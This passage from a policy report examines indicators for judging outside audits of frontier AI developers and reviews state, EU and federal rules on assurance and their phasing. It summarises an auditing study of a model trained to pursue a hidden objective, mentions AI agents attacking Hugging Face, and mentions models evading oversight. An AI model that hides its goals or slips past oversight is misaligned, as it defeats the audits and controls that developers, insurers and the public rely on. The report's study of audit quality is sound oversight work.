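The two ratings overlap on safety frameworks, where the institute's panel used indicators and evidence from SaferAI. If both ratings put the same company first in that area, the second only weakly confirms the first.

### Why ratings from public documents reward disclosure

A rater who works from public documents can't give credit for good work that nobody published and can't easily detect bad work that is described well. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. SaferAI states that it rates whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that documents may not reflect what companies do.

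A company can raise its score substantially by sharing more information, without doing any more safety testing. Information sharing is one of the index's six equally weighted areas, and one indicator in that area is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If xAI raised its information-sharing grade from a D (1.0) to Anthropic's B+ (3.3) and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by about 0.38 (2.3 ÷ 6), from 0.65 to 1.03, and its overall grade would rise from an F to a D.

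SaferAI's rating has a similar weakness. SaferAI calculates that a company that adopted its peers' best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A good lawyer could write that policy in a few weeks, though adopting it would carry legal risk. SaferAI notes that under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

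Disclosure can also count against a company. The index reports that OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the index now recommends that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. Other developers may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism because they did not disclose their practices.

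These ratings are still useful for identifying companies that publish almost nothing. They are much less useful for choosing between two developers that both publish a lot, because the important differences are then in the assurance work itself.

### How strong the evidence is for each kind of indicator

The table applies these findings to the candidate indicators for AI. The judgments about gaming assume that nobody inspects the figures.

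| Kind of indicator | Evidence that it tracks quality | Ease of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose and paid the assurer | Strong from Gujarat, mixed from financial auditing | Moderate: the selection process is hard to fake, but a developer can reward an assurer in other ways |
| Re-performance | Strong from Gujarat, with support from New York | Low if an outsider picks what to repeat, high if the assurer does |
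| Inspection results | Fairly good: they agree with restatements, but samples are small | Moderate |
| Later incidents | Fairly good, judging by restatements, but slow and rare | Moderate: the developer may not report them |
| Relevant expertise | Some from supplier factories, but it made no difference in Gujarat | High |
| Person-days and time | Mixed: helpful in Greece, little or no effect in US data | High |
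| Names of responsible staff | Weak | Low |
| Access, coverage and version match | Almost none from other fields | Moderate |

The last row contains some of the indicators that seem most important for AI. Financial auditors have a legal right to see a company's books, so researchers have had little reason to study what happens when a client grants only partial access. The case for these indicators therefore rests mostly on logic, which doesn't establish how much better an assurer does with grey-box access than with black-box access.

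One small experiment suggests that a published grade for access could track the quality of an audit much better than a figure for time. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how four teams investigated a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. All four teams had three days, so only the grade for access would have distinguished the team that failed.

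Four teams are far too few to settle the matter, and the fourth may have been unlucky or less skilled. But the method is good because the organisers know the right answer and can check whether an assurer found it. Researchers could plant different flaws in several models, assign assurers at random, and vary their time, access and staffing. No one appears to have done this on a large enough scale to test the candidate indicators. Nor has anyone tested whether insurers or banks choose better when they see the indicators than when they see only the conclusion.

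## Who should have to publish

The PCAOB's withdrawn rule would have made audit firms publish figures about themselves, while New York City's hiring law puts the duty to publish on employers. For frontier AI, lawmakers would have to decide which party publishes each indicator and which developers the duty covers.

### Which party can report each indicator

The table divides the 17 candidate indicators by who can report them from their own records and shows what each party would gain by distorting them.

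| Party | Indicators | What it gains by shading them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Selection, internal models, version match, later incidents | It looks well tested and avoids questions about what it left out |
| Assurer | Fee dependence, relevant expertise, person-days, number of findings | It looks thorough and independent |
| Developer and assurer, separately | Publication control, access level, requests granted, time before release, claims examined, time to fix, omissions | The developer looks cooperative, and the assurer avoids offending a client |
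| Overseer or second assurer | Inspection, re-performance | An overseer that finds few bad audits looks effective, and a second assurer may want to win the first one's client |

For the seven indicators in the third row, the developer and the assurer could each publish their own figure. Suppose a developer reports that its assurer had a model for 20 business days, while the assurer reports 12 because the first working version arrived eight days late. Readers would learn about the delay from the mismatch. No law or published proposal appears to require paired figures. They would work less well if the assurer depended on the developer's goodwill, because the assurer might just copy the developer's number.

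Assurers should report free credits and other support in kind next to their fees, because fee dependence doesn't count them. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its fee dependence is 0%. But its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on California state senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are probably less of a temptation than fees, but an insurer would still want to know about them.

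Public bodies' figures need checking too, as the state comptroller's review of New York City's agency showed. An overseer should therefore publish which audits it inspected, so that someone else can repeat a sample of its inspections.

A public registry could collect these figures in the same format, which would help an insurer compare assurers. The registry's staff would gain little by altering an entry. But if the staff don't check the entries, readers may mistake a listing for approval.

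### What laws, codes and proposals require

The table compares the main instruments on outside assurance. "10^26" is the number of computing operations a developer used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside assurance | What the public sees | Who checks the assurer | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it and offer models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25) | External evaluation, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | No routine inspection | August 2, 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2, 2026 |
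| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | None | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Nobody | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | None | Same as SB 53 | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Annual audit of compliance | Summary and redacted audit report | Nobody | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
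| California SB 813 | Assurers that want state designation | None | The state's criteria for designation | A state agency | January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Assurers that audit compliance with state law | None | Registration details | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | January 1, 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | External auditor or evaluator | Nothing required | Nobody | Auditor due by December 31, 2026 |
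| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Models above 10^26, from developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Government examination, possibly with private verifiers later | Safety frameworks, test results and risk reports | Federal regulator | Proposal only |

### Disclosure without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't define "extent", so a developer could probably comply by mentioning third-party evaluators without naming them, as xAI's Grok 4.20 card does.

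New York's law uses the same phrase. The legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier drafts required third-party audits but the final law doesn't. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

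Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties could deter a developer from claiming an outside test that never happened, but omitting the number of days isn't a false statement.

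The law firm Akerman compares this approach to US securities law, in which companies disclose facts and buyers judge for themselves. Listed companies must also have an auditor examine their accounts, but Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

The EU's code involves more outside evaluation, but most of the detail goes to a regulator. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They send the EU's AI Office a report that includes any external evaluators' reports and explains why they chose those evaluators.

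That explanation covers part of the selection indicator, but the public may never see it. Developers publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it but must still comply with the AI Act in some other way.

### What Illinois will make public

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to get a safety audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as a notable difference from the California and New York laws.

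The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. Homewood and colleagues describe this kind of compliance review.

The audit report must include:

- any material deviations from the requirements, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
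- an assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the developer and the auditor may be the only ones who see the full report.

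An insurer would learn more from an Illinois report than from the entries on outside testing in OpenAI's Astra card. An Illinois report by Alder, the invented assurer, would name its three staff and describe its black-box tests. But the law doesn't require Alder to disclose that it spent 15 person-days on the work or that it earned 60% of its revenue from the developer.

Alder could probably take the job too. The law prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest", and it expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but Alder would still want the developer to hire it again next year.

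The law also leaves it mostly to the developer to ensure that the auditor is good. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody has written such standards for frontier safety. No agency licenses these auditors or inspects their files. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to get an audit, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor that does a poor one.

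Outsiders may not see the first reports until late 2028 or even 2029, because the law sets a date for hiring an auditor but no deadline for the auditor to finish. Audits are also annual, so a developer can release a model months before an auditor examines how it handled the release.

Even so, the reports should be useful well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. A London insurer will be able to read an Illinois audit report on the developer's website.

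### California's verifiers and auditor registry

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that focus on assurers, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a designation for *independent verification organisations*, assurers that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. It must also set procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as false statements or poor documentation.

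Designated organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. The first reports are due no sooner than 12 months after designation, and the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to publish them. It also doesn't require figures, so "we receive fees from developers" might be enough.

An earlier draft of the law was more ambitious. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it included state standards for judging whether an AI system substantially exceeds the minimum requirements. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could measure different things. Designation will still matter to insurers because the law also lets courts treat an audit done to a standard identified under it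 as relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone claims that an AI system harmed them.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of AI controls necessary for compliance with state law. The requirement would probably cover audits of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not dangerous-capability tests like Apollo's.

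According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry will publish each auditor's certifications, the standards it applies and its grounds for claiming that its methods are accurate or reliable. Those grounds could be informative if auditors take the requirement seriously. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. The registry must also state that California doesn't endorse the listed auditors.

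AB 1405 requires auditors to write down much of what an insurer would want to know. Each audit report must list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor gives the report only to the developer it audited, which has no duty under this law to publish it. An insurer could still get the report by requiring it as a condition of cover.

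Lawmakers also weakened the rule on auditors who go to work for their clients. Earlier versions banned an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply to the developer as soon as they finish.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers:

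1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and whether a model might hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
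4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles".

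The third layer gives external users very little information for judging an audit. The accord doesn't set qualifications, independence rules or test methods for the auditor, or require anyone to publish the findings. A company could hire Alder, keep the report private and announce that it had passed. The board committee could find out more easily than the public that Alder had spent only 15 person-days, but its members would have to ask.

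On December 3 the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed dates for some of these steps. According to CNA (2026), the White House listed the following:

- **By December 31, 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for its controls, and aims to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

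These dates make the accord more concrete, but the timetable is tight. A company that hires its auditor on December 31 leaves it one month before the committee's deadline. In that time, the auditor might read the company's policies and plan its tests, but it could hardly judge whether controls work over time. None of the published dates is for naming the auditor, so outsiders may not learn who it is.

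The task the White House described in December is also broader than the one in the accord. "Monitoring model safety" could include judging open-ended claims that are hard to cover with a single conclusion. Readers shouldn't assume that a company's auditor has the broader task until the company publishes the auditor's terms.

### Federal proposals

No US federal law requires frontier developers to get outside assurance. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published plans for federal legislation.

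ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), separates two kinds of assurance. *Compliance assurance* checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and *adequacy assurance* checks whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. The Illinois audit provides only compliance assurance. Under ARI's plan, the government would always assess adequacy itself, because deciding how much safety is enough is a matter of public policy.

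Government examiners would do all the compliance work at first, and accredited private verifiers could take on some of it if a healthy market developed. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs. The regulator would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, require rotation, and restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. It would also inspect verifiers' work and investigate any marked difference between two examinations of the same developer.

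These safeguards resemble the reforms that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, except that ARI would still let developers choose some of their verifiers.

ARI proposes publishing developers' frameworks, test results and regular risk reports, but not verifiers' revenue shares, how often two examinations disagreed, or the examination reports themselves. The regulator would have most of the indicators and insurers would have few. This is defensible if the regulator is competent, but publishing the revenue shares and the disagreement rate would take little extra work because the regulator would collect both anyway.

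### Where to set the threshold

All three state laws apply their main duties only to a *large frontier developer*, meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. ARI would replace the revenue test with a threshold of $100 million spent on training in the past year. MultiState reports that New York's original bill similarly combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

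The table applies these tests to five invented companies.

| Company | State laws | ARI's blueprint | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations; $20 billion in revenue; spends $8 billion a year on training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only internally; no revenue; spends $1 billion a year on training | No | Yes | Probably not until it puts the model on the market |
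| Gives away a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations; $40 million in revenue; spends $60 million a year on training | No | No | Yes |
| Still sells a two-year-old model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations; $800 million in revenue; spent $30 million on training last year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs shops with $50 billion in revenue; makes small changes to another company's model | Probably not | No | No |

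Computing power is a convenient test because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts and don't have to wait for results that people might dispute. But it is a poor guide to danger over time. If the computing power needed to reach the same performance fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 with about 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 9), well below the American thresholds. ARI wants its regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

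Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of risk. The second company in the table may have the most dangerous model of the five, yet it would escape the Illinois audit because it sells nothing. Among real companies, Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

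A spending test would cover that company. But ARI's version counts only the past year's spending, so the fourth company could leave the scheme while customers were still using its model. Lawmakers could fix this by covering a developer for as long as anyone uses a model that once qualified.

Lawmakers could also cover only models close to the current frontier. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. A test based on rank wouldn't need updating as models improve. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models come out. Closeness to the frontier is therefore a better way to decide which models to examine first than when to stop examining them.

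For most purposes, ARI's combination of computing power and spending seems better than computing power and revenue. Its main drawback is that it would cover some companies with no revenue, but a company that spends $100 million a year on training can probably afford an audit.

### Do these duties protect large companies?

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, argues that the White House accord helps its signatories lock out competitors. The accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. The six companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so such a law would add little to their costs. Smaller competitors and developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, would have to build all of this from scratch. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the large companies'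 safety campaign as a way to build a moat.

Some evidence supports this worry. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors and that the vendor market became more concentrated. Audits also have fixed costs. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion.

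The main reply is that the state laws exempt small companies from the expensive duties. The independent researchers and most of the mid-sized developers that AI Central worries about would fall below $500 million in revenue. In 2010 Congress similarly gave the smallest listed companies a permanent exemption from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. The accord can't exclude anyone while it remains voluntary, so AI Central's complaint is really about a future law.

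The reply is weaker for companies just above the threshold, and exempt companies below it may still face pressure from customers to publish. If every large developer publishes an audit, a bank may refuse to buy from a small one that doesn't.

The complaint also applies much more to compulsory audits than to indicators. An assurer that has finished its work already has its timesheets and knows its fees. Publishing these might take a day or two, compared with months for an audit.

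Lawmakers could require any developer, whatever its size, to publish basic indicators about an outside examination if it cites that examination in a system card or an advertisement. These would include who paid and how long the assurer had. Nobody appears to have proposed this for frontier AI. A small developer could avoid this requirement by not citing the examination. Large developers might be tempted to do the same, so the law would still have to require them to report on outside evaluation.

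Rules can also entrench some assurers. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules. They also satisfy the reporting rules if they cover the required subjects. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that accountants already use. A small laboratory that is excellent at attacking models may find these rules harder to meet than an accounting firm with no such experience. Published indicators of expertise could help the laboratory compete if customers looked at them.

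### Open-weight developers

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. Under these laws, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify. A large open-weight developer therefore has the same duties as a company that sells access through an API.

The indicators would work differently, however. Anyone can compare the *hash* of a downloaded file, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash of the version the assurer tested to confirm that the two are the same. Re-performance is also easier because a second assurer doesn't need the developer's permission to examine the weights. The indicators for requests granted and publication control matter less for the same reason, although an assurer would still need the developer's help to examine training data or internal decisions.

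Other indicators are less informative for open-weight models. The developer can't see most uses of its model, so it would miss many later incidents. A test with the safeguards on is almost no guide to what criminals could do with the model, because they can remove the safeguards. The report should make clear whether the assurer tried fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities. The time the assurer has before release also matters more than it does for a model behind an API, because the developer can't recall the copies if the assurer later finds a serious problem.

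Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards would probably not count as a frontier developer under California's definition, because they didn't use 10^26 operations themselves. Publication duties can't do much about such people, and can only let customers and insurers see what the original developer learned before releasing the weights.

### Models that never leave the company

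The state laws require developers to publish the extent of outside evaluation when they make a model available to others, but not when they keep it for their own staff. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they set or agree on another schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

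Illinois is a partial exception. Its law requires a developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An auditor checks each year whether the developer follows that framework, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. From 2028, outsiders may therefore learn something about how well a company controls models it never released, if the company has enough revenue to need an audit.

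ARI would go further and count internal use as deployment, so its standards and examinations would apply before a company released anything. It argues that a model can develop dangerous capabilities while only the developer's staff have access to it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this view.

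## How obligations could be phased in

A law that required all 17 candidate indicators from its first day would call for some figures that nobody can yet produce. For example, frontier AI has no overseer to report inspection results, and assurers have hardly ever repeated each other's work. Lawmakers could instead start by requiring a few simple facts and add more later.

### What a phased duty can vary

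A phased obligation can be made less demanding at first in five ways. The precedents come from financial auditing and from sustainability reporting, where companies publish figures such as their greenhouse gas emissions.

| What can vary | Gentle start | Later stage | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies the duty covers | The largest | Smaller ones too | The EU began sustainability reporting with its largest listed companies, banks and insurers |
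| Which indicators they report | Simple facts, such as who paid | Measures that need new methods | California's regulator proposes to start with 5 of 15 categories of supply-chain emissions |
| Who sees the indicators | A regulator | The public | The PCAOB keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality control confidential for at least 12 months |
| How strongly someone checks them | Not at all, or with limited assurance | With reasonable assurance | The EU and California both planned this step |
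| What the penalty punishes | Failing to file | Filing wrong figures too | California will do this for supply-chain emissions until 2030 |

Lawmakers can adjust each of these separately, but a weak requirement on one can undo the benefit of a strong requirement on another. For example, an insurer gains little from a carefully checked figure if only the regulator sees it.

### How much work assurers can take on

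The most practical reason to phase in obligations is that few assurers are qualified. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety assessment. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, METR between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20.

Funding has since grown faster than staffing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Larger firms are also entering the field. Accenture's AI business, Faculty,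 will embed staff at Anthropic, though Anthropic will pay for them.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that hiring is difficult because few people understand both AI and auditing, and AI companies often hire those who do. Miles Brundage told Kahn that teams could combine staff from audit firms, security companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

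The total number of staff seems to be only part of the problem. As a rough calculation, if 300 people each spent 110 days a year on examinations, they would supply 33,000 person-days, enough for about 137 examinations as large as the one by Birch, the invented assurer that spent 240 person-days. The 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 wouldn't need that many. But a six-person embedded team at each company would occupy 72 people, almost a quarter of the total. An expert on biological weapons also can't do the work of an expert on deception, and developers may release several models in the same month.

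More staff wouldn't help much without better access. Some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Axios, 2026). Several testers often share one connection to the model that caps their requests, so they can't run large evaluations in time. Phasing in the duty would give assurers time to recruit, but lawmakers would have to address access separately.

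Phasing also gives people time to agree on measures. Nobody has settled whether an automated test that runs overnight counts toward person-days, or whether a safety claim with three parts counts once or three times. People also haven't agreed on what makes an audit adequate. California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should set standards for adequate audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

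### What each assurance level costs, and when it could be ready

Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of their four AI Assurance Levels "with very high uncertainty" and gave a date by which each could be ready. The last column compares those dates with what had happened by December 2026.

| Level | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
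| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement | Ready, with early pilots done | In use |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per engagement | Early to mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets | Developers have granted much of the access, but no published audit appears to claim this level |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Several requirements missing |
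| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | No public sign that it is feasible |

The best candidate for AAL-2 is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Forkast dates to May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But AAL-2 also requires an auditor to repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that customers use the model it examined. METR didn't need to do either, because its report was about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit he founded plans to run pilot audits, but AVERI doesn't appear to have published any results.

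AAL-3 now looks very unlikely by early 2027. It requires an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit, and nobody has created one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that relies on government-licensed assurers, was still under debate in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The dates in the table were conditional on investment, so missing them doesn't show that the methods are impossible.

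For most large developers, cost is a weak reason to delay. An AAL-1 engagement at the top of the price range would cost 0.12% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. If that developer released six models a year and paid for a separate engagement on each, it would spend 0.72% of revenue ($3.6 million). Cost matters more for small developers, since a single engagement would cost 1.5% to 3% of revenue for one that earns $20 million.

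### The case against phasing

A lenient first stage can become permanent, because companies and assurers build their procedures around it and then have a reason to oppose the next one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. If the law requires developers only to state who tested the model, many will stop there. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in the same article that strong legal requirements can prevent testing done only for show. This is a reason to start with a demanding duty.

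A slow start could also let bad habits take hold among assurers. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety, because penalties for bad work are small and come years later. He cites the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who faced a fine of only $745,000. If inspections are phased in last, careless assurers will have several years to win clients from careful ones.

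AI also changes faster than most legal timetables. GPT-6 Astra came out less than three months after METR evaluated its predecessor. At that pace, a three-year first stage would cover about 12 generations of a developer's best model.

### The step the EU removed

Under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), the EU planned to increase in stages both the number of companies that had to report and the level of assurance required. The largest companies published their first reports in 2025 with limited assurance, and smaller companies were to follow in later years. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found that auditors and companies could manage the change.

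The EU won't move to reasonable assurance for sustainability reporting. In 2025 it postponed reporting for companies that hadn't yet started, and in February 2026 it adopted a directive that cut the requirements (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*, 2026). The directive also removed the Commission's duty to set reasonable-assurance standards, to spare companies extra cost and complexity (Mondaq, *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now*).

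Omnibus I also limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This exempted about 80% of the companies previously covered, according to *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Nexio Projects.

Limited assurance remains mandatory for the rest. The Commission has until July 1, 2027 to adopt a common standard for it, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026). The standard could therefore arrive about two years after auditors signed their first conclusions.

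### California's changing dates

California's SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *Scope 1* covers emissions from a company's own operations, *Scope 2* covers the energy it buys, and *Scope 3* covers its suppliers and customers. (The law has no connection with SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.)

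| Reporting year | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | Scopes 1 and 2, with limited assurance | Reports were due on November 10, without any required assurance |
| 2027 | Add Scope 3 | Limited assurance for Scopes 1 and 2; 5 of the 15 Scope 3 categories, if the regulator adopts its proposal |
| 2030 | Reasonable assurance for Scopes 1 and 2 | Still planned, but outside the rules the regulator is now writing |

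The California Air Resources Board missed its July 2025 deadline for writing the state's climate disclosure rules (SDG News, *KPMG: California Confirms 2026 Start for Climate Disclosure Laws Despite Regulatory Delays*, 2025). It then moved the first reporting date from June 30, 2026 to August 10 (Mondaq, *Updated Guidance On Compliance With California's Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2025), and later to November 10. The rules took effect on October 12, which gave companies less than a month to prepare their first reports, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

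CARB also made the first year much easier for companies. It decided not to enforce the limited assurance requirement in 2026 (National Law Review, *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline*, 2026). Companies that weren't collecting emissions data when CARB announced its approach in December 2024 could send a letter saying so instead of a report. CARB plans to publish the reports and letters, and aims to post the overall outcome by early February 2027 (The Legal 500, *SB 253 Is Official*, 2026).

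The 2030 step might still not take effect. CARB's current rulemaking doesn't cover it, according to BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261*, and a federal appeals court has yet to rule on a challenge to the law.

### Why some steps lasted

In the EU, the move to reasonable assurance depended on a later decision by the Commission, so opponents only had to remove a step that nobody had started preparing for. California's legislature put the 2030 date for reasonable assurance in the law itself, so CARB can't repeal it. But the original law also contained the 2026 date for limited assurance, and CARB declined to enforce it. A date in a statute is harder to cancel than a promise to review, but it does little to ensure that a regulator that isn't ready will enforce it.

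Unfinished rules were a large part of the problem in California. Companies can't easily hire an assurer before they know which standards the regulator will accept, and CARB is still preparing its list of accepted standards for 2027 (Morgan Lewis, *CARB Extends SB 253 Deadline and Previews 2027 Reporting Rules*, 2026). An AI law that set a date for inspections without providing for an inspector would have the same weakness.

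CARB's approach to Scope 3 is more promising. It chose the first five categories, such as business travel and purchased goods, partly because companies already have better data and methods for them, according to Mondaq's *CARB Previews Next Phase Of SB 253* (2026). Until 2030, the law penalises companies over Scope 3 only if they don't file (Terrascope, *SB 253 compliance roadmap*, 2026), so they can publish uncertain estimates without risking a fine for honest mistakes. CARB hasn't said when the other ten categories would become mandatory, so reporting could stay limited to the first five indefinitely.

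Sustainability rules affected thousands of companies, many with little experience of this kind of reporting, whereas a frontier AI duty might cover a dozen well-funded developers. Those developers would have less reason to complain about cost, but a dozen companies can organise against the next stage more easily than thousands can.

### Dates, capabilities and incidents as triggers

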